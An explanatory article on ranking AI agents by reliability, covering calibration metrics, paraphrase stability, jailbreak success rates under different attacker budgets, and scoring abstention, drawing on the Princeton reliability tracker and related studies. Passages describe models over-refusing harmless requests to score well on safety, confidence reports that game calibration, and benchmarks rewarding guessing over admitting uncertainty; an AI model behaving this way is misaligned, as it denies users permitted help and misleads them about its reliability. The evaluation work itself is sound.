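# Ranking AI systems by reliability: what is lost when several measures become one order

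## Reliability profiles and rank orders

A reliability ranking orders AI systems by how far people can depend on them, which is different from how often they succeed. Suppose two systems each have an accuracy of 60%, meaning that they get 60% of tasks right. One completes the same 60% of tasks every time, while the other succeeds unpredictably on about 60% of its attempts at every task. An operator can find the tasks that the first system fails and give them to a person, but cannot do this for the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain consistency across runs. The paper studies AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking or searching the web.

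Consistency is only one of the things people mean by reliability. Another is calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a code-review agent reports 90% confidence in warnings that are correct 55% of the time, so a team that lets those warnings block changes automatically holds up a lot of sound work. Calibration is not enough without discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

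Paraphrase stability is how well performance holds up when users word the same request differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Adversarial robustness is how well performance or safe behaviour holds up against inputs designed to break it, such as a web page with hidden instructions for any agent that reads it. Good paraphrase stability is weak evidence of adversarial robustness, because a paraphrase test samples the ways ordinary users word their requests, while an attacker keeps searching until some wording works.

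Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. Severity is how much harm a failure does. Two file-management agents may both succeed on 80% of tasks, yet one fails by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by deleting them from a shared drive. These definitions don't tie one property to another, so a system whose stated confidence matches its accuracy can still fail when a prompt contains a typo.

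### Why people want a single order

A buyer chooses one system or a few, and so must prefer some systems to others however many measures the test report includes. Regulators want criteria that an auditor can check, and Rabanser and colleagues expect that minimum reliability scores may become conditions of procurement and certification in health care, finance and law. Developers want a target, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that plain accuracy is appealing partly because a single success rate is easy to optimise. Journalists have space to report only the top system.

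Buyers, regulators and developers all ask for a ranking, but they need different things from it. A buyer mostly needs to know which systems are at the top, and a regulator needs to know which ones meet a threshold. A developer may only need to know whether this version beats the last one. The full order from first to fifteenth is mainly a convenience for publishing, but the temptation to produce one is strong. Rabanser and colleagues advise practitioners to look at the individual metrics that matter for their own use and not to rely on the aggregate alone, yet their public leaderboard ranks agents by an aggregate.

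### The Princeton tracker

That leaderboard is Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from March 2024. The team ran each model on two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated airline passenger and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

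Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off random sampling, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as server load. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task as a hurried user might, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. In further runs, they made tool calls fail 20% of the time at random, or changed field names and date formats in the data the agent received. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and graded how serious each breach was.

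All this yields twelve metrics in four groups, each running from 0 to 1 with higher scores better:

- consistency: whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same;
- predictability: calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which penalises faults in either;
- robustness: how much accuracy survives tool failures, altered data formats and paraphrase;
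- safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly.

The overall score is a plain mean of three groups:

overall = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

The overall score is a mean that directly includes eight of the twelve metrics. It excludes safety because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. For predictability, it includes only the Brier score, so the separate columns for calibration and discrimination are only informational.

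Rabanser and colleagues leave out two of the properties described above. They state that they did not test adversarial attacks, and none of their metrics scores abstention. The closest they come to measuring abstention is an appendix that plots how accuracy would change if a user discarded the answers in which an agent had least confidence. On τ-bench, most agents did no better on this test than if the user had discarded answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly well. The test measures how a user could use the confidence scores afterwards, not whether an agent declines to answer on its own. An agent could therefore rank first in this table and still guess when it doesn't know the answer, or be easy to attack.

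The table is undated, but its contents place it in mid-2026. Its newest model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out on 19 May 2026, and the team notes that it had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The figures differ from those in the paper's earlier preprint, partly because of the new models and partly because the team corrected two problems. The outcome-consistency metric had mistakenly given a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and some agents had been able to reach GAIA's answers during the test.

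Their main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Comparing these ranges makes the finding look somewhat stronger than it is. Robustness is the ratio of disturbed to undisturbed accuracy, so a weak agent can score well on it, as the agent with 16.7% accuracy does with 0.92. This definition narrows the range of the overall score regardless of which agents are tested. The GAIA result is harder to explain this way, because rescaling the score would not produce a gain where there was none.

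### Profiles and dominance

A reliability profile is the list of a system's scores on separate reliability properties, kept apart. The tracker's main figures average each agent's results on the two benchmarks, and five of its 15 profiles, reduced to the four groups, look like this:

| Overall rank | Overall score | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
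| 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 74.6% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 79.0% |
| 3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 80.0% |
| 6 (GPT-5.5) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 71.1% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 50.3% |

We identified two of the agents by matching their average scores to rows. The average of the scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash on Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google matches the third row, and the average of those on the university's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 matches the sixth. We refer to the other agents by rank.

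Of the 15 agents, a different one leads each group. The second-ranked agent is the most consistent, the first-ranked is the most predictable, and Gemini 3.5 Flash has the best safety score. The seventh-ranked agent, which gets only half its tasks right, is the most robust.

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. For instance, the first-ranked agent dominates the eighth, whose scores in the same four groups are 0.73, 0.74, 0.92 and 0.96. No weighting of these four groups gives a reason to prefer the eighth. But none of the five agents in the table dominates another, because in each of the ten pairs, each agent scores higher than the other in at least one group. This is true even of GPT-5.5, which does not have the top score in any group.

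Ranking systems by dominance alone therefore gives a partial order, which leaves a pair unranked when neither system dominates the other. A leaderboard displays a total order, which ranks every pair. On the printed two-decimal scores, dominance ranks 46 of the 105 pairs among the 15 agents and leaves 59 unranked. The five agents above are the only ones that no other agent dominates.

Any weighted average that gives all four groups positive weight will put the 46 settled pairs in the same order. The order of the other 59 depends on a judgement about how much each group should count, for example consistency relative to robustness, and the test data cannot supply that judgement. The tracker's plain mean reflects one such judgement, since it weights its three groups equally and gives safety no weight.

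Measuring more properties makes the problem worse, because an extra measure can break a case of dominance but can never create one between two agents that each already lead on some measure. Even the first agent no longer dominates the eighth once the four groups are split into twelve metrics, because the eighth scores 0.99 on altered data formats and the first scores 0.98. Hardly anyone would choose an agent for that difference, which may well be noise, but strict dominance ignores the size of differences. Tests of adversarial robustness and abstention would add two more measures on which the order could reverse, and those reversals might be large.

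### What a rank leaves out

A system's ordinal rank is one plus the number of systems above it in the order. The tracker's team turns a profile into a rank in two steps, each of which loses information: it reduces the groups to a single score, then converts that score to a rank.

The second step loses the size of the gaps. First and second place differ by 0.01 on the overall score, while sixth and seventh differ by 0.04. The agents ranked fourth, fifth and sixth are all listed as 0.84, so a reader who sees only the ranks would imagine a decline that doesn't appear in the listed scores.

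Combining the measures into one overall score hides how agents differ. The agents in tenth and eleventh place both score 0.76 overall, but the tenth scores 0.76 for consistency, 0.59 for predictability and 0.93 for robustness, while the eleventh scores 0.70, 0.74 and 0.85. A company whose internal systems often time out might want the tenth for its robustness. A company that plans to send doubtful cases to its staff, based on the agent's own confidence, would do better with the eleventh because it is more predictable. The overall score also leaves out accuracy, which is 27.6% for the tenth agent and 46.7% for the eleventh.

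An overall rank also averages the two benchmarks. On Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, GPT-5.5 is second of 15 agents, with an overall score of 0.89. Its score falls to 0.79 on GAIA, mostly because its consistency drops from 0.84 to 0.61, and it ranks sixth when the two benchmarks are averaged. An airline that chose a customer-service agent from the overall list would see five agents above GPT-5.5, although at least four of them did worse on the airline tasks.

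## Measuring calibration, paraphrase stability and adversarial robustness

Anyone ranking AI systems has to choose a metric for each property before averaging benchmarks or weighting groups. That choice determines much of the final order, because calibration and robustness can each be measured in several ways, and two reasonable metrics for the same property can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

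### Three ways to score confidence

The usual metrics for confidence all use the stated confidence c for each task, which is between 0 and 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

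calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every success ranked above every failure, and 0.5 means confidence ranked them no better than chance.

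The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)², the squared difference between confidence c and outcome y. Lower is better for both the Brier score and calibration error, so the Princeton tracker subtracts each from 1.

Rabanser and colleagues give an example of how these measures can give different results. Suppose two code-review agents are each right 70% of the time. Agent A always reports 70% confidence, while Agent B reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

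| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.125 | A |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.029 | B |

Agent A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. Agent B is slightly underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong, so its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125. On the Brier score, A gets 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and B gets 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.3², or about 0.029.

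Almost any user would prefer B, because they could accept every answer given at 95% confidence, check the rest, and catch all the mistakes. Agent A's perfect calibration is also easy to achieve, since any developer who knows an agent's average accuracy can have it report that number as its confidence in every answer. Calibration error also depends on how the tester bins the answers. If all of B's answers go into one bin, the mean confidence is 75.5% against an accuracy of 70%, and the error drops from 0.125 to 0.055 with no change in the agent.

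AUROC has a different weakness, because it uses only the order of the confidence scores. An agent that reports 99% when right and 98% when wrong gets a perfect 1, yet a company that accepts everything above 90% would accept every mistake. AUROC suits a user who can set the threshold after seeing the scores, as in Rabanser and colleagues' example of letting the most confident half of the answers through and sending the others to a person. AUROC is also noisy when failures are rare. An agent that solves 80% of the 26 airline tasks fails only about five in each run, so its AUROC depends entirely on how the confidence scores for those five compare with the rest.

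The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. If the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty for stating c is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when c = p. The second term is a problem for anyone building a ranking, though, because it remains even when the agent is perfectly honest, and its size depends on how often the agent succeeds. On the tracker's scale, an agent with 50% accuracy that always reports 50% scores 0.75. An agent with 80% accuracy that always reports 80% scores 0.84. Both have an AUROC of only 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues want their metrics to be independent of raw accuracy, but with the Brier score some accuracy gets back in.

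In the tracker, Gemini 3.5 Flash has an accuracy of 80.0% and a Brier-based score of 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence after every task. Twelve of the 15 agents would likewise have scored higher by always reporting their own average accuracy, and only those ranked first, fifth and sixth beat that baseline. The comparison is slightly unfair because an agent can't know its average in advance, but it suggests that most of these confidence reports contain little usable information about individual tasks.

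The way Rabanser and colleagues collected the confidence reports may be partly responsible. They gave each agent its own transcript and a list of things to consider, such as errors along the way or ambiguities in the question, and asked it to rate its confidence. They chose this method because users of commercial models generally can't see the model's internal probabilities. A different prompt, or a second model as judge, might produce different scores for the same agent.

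The choice of metric affects whether agents seem to be getting more predictable. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

### Swapping one metric in the tracker

Anyone can replace the Brier score in the tracker's overall mean with calibration or AUROC, since Princeton University publishes all three for every agent. The table shows how six of the 15 agents rank under each of the three versions.

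| Published rank | Accuracy | AUROC | Overall, with Brier | Overall, with calibration | Overall, with AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.75 | 0.87 (1st) | 0.90 (1st) | 0.84 (1st) |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.66 | 0.86 (2nd) | 0.88 (2nd) | 0.82 (2nd) |
| 3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 80.0% | 0.54 | 0.85 (3rd) | 0.85 (5th) | 0.76 (joint 8th) |
| 6 (GPT-5.5) | 71.1% | 0.74 | 0.84 (6th) | 0.86 (3rd) | 0.81 (3rd) |
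| 8 | 62.2% | 0.71 | 0.80 (8th) | 0.80 (8th) | 0.79 (6th) |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.59 | 0.76 (10th) | 0.75 (11th) | 0.76 (joint 8th) |

Using AUROC moves Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent, from third to a tie for eighth with an agent that gets barely a quarter of its tasks right. The agents and the weights are the same in both rankings.

Kendall's tau puts a number on the disagreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Between the published order and the AUROC version, 85 of the 105 pairs agree, 18 reverse and two become ties, so tau is 0.64. For the calibration version it is 0.86. (These figures use the printed two-decimal scores, so the closest pairs could go either way.)

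Part of the movement occurs because Brier-based scores vary more, from 0.43 to 0.84, than AUROC, which runs from 0.54 to 0.75. With AUROC in the formula, predictability separates the agents less, so consistency and robustness have more influence on the order. The weaker agents gain most from this, because severe overconfidence had greatly lowered their Brier-based scores.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is not necessarily the eighth most reliable agent. Its AUROC of 0.54 means its confidence scores hardly distinguish its successes from its failures. This should matter a great deal to a buyer who plans to review answers by confidence, but one who will never look at the scores has no reason to prefer either ranking.

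### Paraphrase stability

For rewording, the tracker uses a clamped ratio:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on the original wording, 1)

"Clamped" means that any ratio above 1 counts as 1. Dividing by the original accuracy keeps a strong agent from scoring well just because it is strong, but the ratio doesn't show how many tasks the user loses. An agent whose accuracy drops from 20% to 18% after rewording scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 80% to 72%, although the first loses two successes per hundred tasks and the second loses eight.

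A more serious weakness is that the ratio compares two averages. If rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, the average doesn't change and the ratio is a perfect 1. This happens often. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. The researchers had a language model write several paraphrases of each question, discarded those too close to the original wording, and then ran two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that the meaning matched in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers also turned off random sampling when the models answered, so that differences would come from the wording.

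Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when the team took its majority verdict across all wordings, yet the two verdicts differed on 23.1% of the questions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but it changed the answer on 8% to 23% of items.

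The table uses Faghih and colleagues' TruthfulQA results for five models to compare the available metrics directly. The ratio and the "still right" column are calculated from the published figures, using the average over all wordings as an approximation of accuracy on paraphrases.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average over wordings | Clamped ratio | Right on every wording | Originally right answers still right on every wording | Questions with conflicting verdicts |
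|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 0.97 | 58.5% | 77% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 0.94 | 44.1% | 68% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 0.99 | 40.2% | 71% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 47.4% | 49.9% | 1.00 | 31.9% | 67% | 31.4% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 1.00 | 16.9% | 47% | 47.4% |

Qwen-3 4B gets a perfect clamped ratio because its average went up slightly, yet it has the most conflicting verdicts of all 13 models. GPT-4.1 has the fewest but ranks in the bottom half by clamped ratio. On this benchmark, ranking models by clamped ratio comes close to reversing their order from fewest to most conflicting verdicts.

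The worst-case measure counts a question only if the model gets every wording right. This fits a setting where users phrase the same question differently and all of them need a correct answer. But it adds very little as a separate column in a ranking, because it puts the 13 models in the same order as their plain accuracy on TruthfulQA, except that GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3 8B swap places. A model with low accuracy can't get many questions right on every wording.

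Worst-case scores also depend on the number of wordings tested, so they are hard to interpret when that number isn't reported. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of success on each wording, it gets all of five wordings right 77% of the time and all of twenty right 36% of the time. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which introduces a system for generating paraphrases that expose factual errors, compares the error rate on a single paraphrase with the worst case over five. Larger models generally had lower error rates on one paraphrase, but many of their correct answers still failed on at least one of five.

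Measuring agreement counts every change, so gains and losses can't cancel out. But a model that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect score. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.1 8B had conflicting verdicts on 4.2% of questions, the lowest rate among the 13 models. It answered 0.9% of the questions correctly and declined to answer nearly all the rest. GPT-4.1 had conflicting verdicts on 29.7%, largely because it tried to answer and was sometimes right.

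Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each of some 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Consistency correlated negatively with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51) and positively among larger models (0.79). Several of the weakest models had almost the same accuracy as one another on each benchmark, as one would expect if they kept choosing the same option number regardless of the question.

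The tester also has to decide what counts as the same answer. Two different wrong numbers count as the same if the tester records only whether each answer is right or wrong, but not if the tester records the numbers themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-3 0.6B's most common verdict (right or wrong) covered 84.0% of a problem's wordings on average, but its most common number covered only 66.7%.

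None of these metrics suits every purpose, but the share of originally right answers that stay right seems the best single choice for a reliability column. Newly right answers can't offset newly wrong ones, a model gets no credit for consistent mistakes, and the measure depends less on accuracy than the worst-case score does. GPT-4o, for example, is fifth of the 13 models on accuracy and second on this measure. The measure still requires a fixed number of paraphrases, and it is based on few questions when a model initially gets few right.

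### Does rewording change the order of models?

In several studies, paraphrasing a benchmark mostly did not reorder its leaderboard. Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy fell for most models, but Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Yet on average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared 47 models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* and found a rank correlation of 0.997, with no model moving more than three places.

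Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found that rankings changed more on harder tasks. They tested 23 models, replacing words with synonyms in one experiment and rearranging sentences in another. Tau was 0.98 and 0.99 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but between 0.87 and 0.93 on a reading test and a set of clinical cases. On the reading test, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth place to twelfth when words were replaced with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from fourteenth to ninth when sentences were rearranged.

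These results are about the order of models by accuracy and do not show that the models are equally stable. If anything, they show that a column for "accuracy on paraphrased questions" would nearly duplicate the accuracy column, so a ranking that includes both mostly counts accuracy twice. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study of models that score how well robots carry out instructions, found cases where average accuracy was better but stability under paraphrase was weaker.

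A fall in accuracy isn't always evidence of instability either, because the new wording is sometimes harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points even for models with no special exposure to it. Synonyms can also replace technical terms. In an example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which could well make someone who knows the theory hesitate. Synonyms lowered models' scores on MMLU by 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for rearranged sentences, and some of that difference probably reflects lost technical terms. If so, it makes sense that larger models lost more on MMLU, since they knew more of the terminology.

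Memorisation is another possible cause. Xiao and Cheng also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these models fell 17 places when they scored GSM8K on paraphrases instead of the original questions. A model trained on the paraphrases did not fall, so a published set of paraphrases will stop being a fair test once developers train on it.

All of these models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and the drops may differ in size for newer systems. Results for the tracker's newer models suggest that differences remain. Their prompt-robustness scores range from 0.76 to 0.96, and Rabanser and colleagues describe this as the robustness metric that still separates models, since most agents score near the ceiling on tool failures and altered data formats. Rewording did little harm to most leading agents on the airline tasks, but it did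 much more to several agents on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can run the wrong web search.

The tracker's top agent ranks only tenth of 15 on prompt robustness, with a score of 0.84. This hardly affects its overall rank because prompt robustness, as one of three metrics in one of three groups, makes up one ninth of the overall score. The difference between the best and worst agents on this metric changes the overall score by about 0.02. If prompt robustness alone determined its group's score, as the Brier score does for predictability, the second-ranked agent would lead by 0.85 to 0.83. That design would be defensible, since most agents score nearly the same on the group's other two metrics.

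It would also put more weight on a metric with known faults. The tenth-ranked agent, with 27.6% accuracy, has the third-best prompt robustness at 0.91, and the ratio doesn't measure how many of the agent's individual answers changed. Rabanser and colleagues also checked their paraphrases less than Faghih and colleagues did. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve the meaning, but the only filter they describe removed formatting debris and variants of fewer than ten characters. Some of the measured loss could come from paraphrases that left something out.

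### Adversarial robustness and the attacker's budget

The result of an adversarial test depends on both the system and how hard the attacker searches. Unlike accuracy on a fixed test, an attack success rate of 2% describes a model only if the tester also states the attacker's limits: how many attempts they had, what they could see of the system, and how much time and computing power they could use.

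Attempts matter most, and the arithmetic is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred.

Allowing more attempts can also reverse the order of two systems. Suppose system X has a 2% chance of complying on each attempt at any forbidden request, while system Y always complies with 5% of forbidden requests and never with the rest. These numbers are invented, but both patterns are plausible.

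| Attempts per request | X gives way on | Y gives way on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% of requests | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

A tester who makes one attempt per request will rank X as safer. From the third attempt on, Y is safer, and by the hundredth it is far safer. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, which makes the success rate rise faster with repeated attempts, and providers can block accounts, which slows the rise. Either way, testers cannot work out the hundred-attempt figure from the single-attempt one.

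Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. They conclude that attack success varies with what the attacker knows and can do, the number of attempts, the judge who decides whether an attack worked, and the defences in place. They did not compare numbers between papers when differences in protocol changed what was measured, or treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear. They also found no single protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models, so someone building a ranking cannot simply copy each developer's own figure into a column.

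Even under one protocol, the tester has to choose between the average and the worst case. Suppose three kinds of attack each succeed 10% of the time against one system, and 1%, 1% and 25% of the time against another. The average is the success rate of an attacker who picks a method at random each time, and by that measure the second system is slightly safer, at 9% compared with 10%. But an attacker who can try all three will soon settle on the most effective one, which succeeds 25% of the time against the second system and only 10% against the first.

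*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that has tested more than 120 models under one stated threat model, in which the attacker can send unlimited queries but cannot see inside the system. The platform scores adversarial robustness, meaning accuracy on language tasks when the text has been deliberately changed to mislead the model, separately from jailbreak robustness, meaning whether the model keeps to its safety rules under pressure. This separation is sensible because a model can be good at one and bad at the other. But each score is a plain mean of its tests. A model that resisted every attack in two of the three jailbreak tests and none in the third would score about 67%, although an attacker with unlimited queries would get through every time.

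Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters on because users interact with the filtered system. That choice suits buyers of the finished service, but it is less useful to a company that plans to run an open model on its own servers without those filters.

A model can also easily resist attacks by refusing too many requests. Deniz and colleagues report that a model can score 99.3 out of 100 for safety alignment while refusing one in three harmless requests. As with the model that rarely answered SimpleQA questions, a model can score well on one measure by not doing the job, so a jailbreak score should be reported with a measure of unnecessary refusals.

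Some differences are large enough that these choices may not matter much. In one comparison, Deniz and colleagues found adversarial robustness of 56.9 and 2.6 for two models with the same base architecture, and attributed the lower score to the way that model's developers had trained it on another model's outputs. But a different number of attempts could easily reverse a gap of two or three points between neighbours on a leaderboard.

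Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers set the numbers of attempts in advance and report results for each. A table of attack success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, with the most effective kind of attack listed separately, would let readers see whether two systems change places in the ranking. Anyone who needs a single column still has to choose one number of attempts, and the right number depends on the system's exposure to attack. A public chatbot will face people who try thousands of times, while an internal tool with logins and a daily limit may only have to withstand a few attempts from each user.

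## Scoring abstention

Abstention is harder to score than stability or resistance to attack because more of it is not always better. When a system declines a question, the user avoids an error if the system would have been wrong, but loses a correct answer if it would have been right. A count of abstentions includes both cases, and the tester usually can't separate them because there is no answer to check.

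Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B answers 70, gets 56 right and 14 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. Coverage, the share of questions a system answers, is 100% for A and 70% for B. Selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right, is 60% for A and 80% for B. Neither number is much use alone, because a system can get full coverage by never abstaining, and 100% selective accuracy by answering one question correctly and abstaining on the rest.

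If B is the same model as A with an added rule to stay silent when unsure, A's results show that B held back 4 right answers and 26 wrong ones. With two unrelated models, the tester would not know this.

A risk-coverage curve shows a system's error rate at every possible confidence cut-off. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and works out the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. For the model behind A and B, the error rate is 40% at full coverage and 20% at 70% coverage. Useless confidence scores would give an error rate of about 40% at every level of coverage, while perfect ones would give zero up to 60% coverage and 14% at 70%. Rabanser and colleagues use the same idea in an appendix, where they discard each agent's least confident answers.

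The curve suits a user who will choose a confidence cut-off, but it can't always rank two systems, because their curves can cross. It also requires a confidence score for every answer. If a system declines some questions but gives no scores, the tester can plot only one point on its curve.

Over-refusal is declining a request that the system should have answered. Researchers mostly use the term for safety refusals, as when a model won't explain how to "kill" a computer process. Deniz and colleagues measure it with four sets of prompts: plainly harmless requests, requests close to the limit of what is safe, requests with misleading wording or context, and prompts from real use that models often decline. They use separate judges to distinguish safety refusals from other failures to answer. A ranking should also score the two separately, because a model that lacks a fact needs a different fix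 from one that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

### The price of a wrong answer

Any single score for a system that can abstain sets an exchange rate between a wrong answer and no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs w points. A system with probability p of being right expects to earn

p − (1 − p)w

by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than w/(1 + w). A tester who wants answering to pay only above a confidence of t therefore sets t = w/(1 + w), which rearranges to

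w = t/(1 − t)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call t a confidence target and propose stating it in the test's instructions. (They print the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Plain accuracy is the case where t and w are both zero. On the 100 questions, A scores 60 − 40w and B scores 56 − 14w:

| Confidence target t | Penalty w | System A | System B |
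|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 56 |
| 0.13 | 0.15 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −70 |

A leads on accuracy, but B leads once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.15 of the credit for a right one. If B is the same system as A with a cut-off added, the break-even target is A's accuracy on the questions B skipped, which is 4 out of 30, or about 13%. Someone who wants ideas and can check them in seconds might accept answers with a 13% chance of being right, but hardly anyone looking up a drug dose would.

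A system scores above zero only if its selective accuracy is higher than t. At t = 0.9, both systems score below zero, so they would rank behind a system that never answers. This ranking is reasonable if an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, because then nobody should use either system without checking its answers.

The table assumes that each system answers the same questions whatever the penalty. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a system told the target can answer more questions when the penalty for errors is low and fewer when it is high, so one model may be best at every target. If testers don't disclose the target, each system must decide when to abstain without it, and no imperfect model will be best in general. Some of the reversals caused by changing the penalty may therefore occur because testers didn't tell the systems the target.

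### Does right-or-wrong grading cause guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, use the same arithmetic to explain why models invent facts. They first argue that initial training leads models to make some false statements even when the training text has no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training.

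Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this, much as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers encourages students to fill in every blank. When a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. A model that always guesses when unsure will then outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing false claims.

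They conclude that adding tests for invented facts won't help much while the main tests still favour guessing, and that testers should add confidence targets to the main tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about incentives with a similar list of benchmarks.

The arithmetic is correct, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much leaderboards influence training. The best evidence that right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing concerns the rewards developers use in training. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using right-or-wrong rewards to train models to reason often worsens their calibration and leads to more wrong answers in other subjects. Adding a Brier score to the reward improved both accuracy and calibration. Developers can therefore fix much of the problem in their own training,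 without waiting for leaderboards to change.

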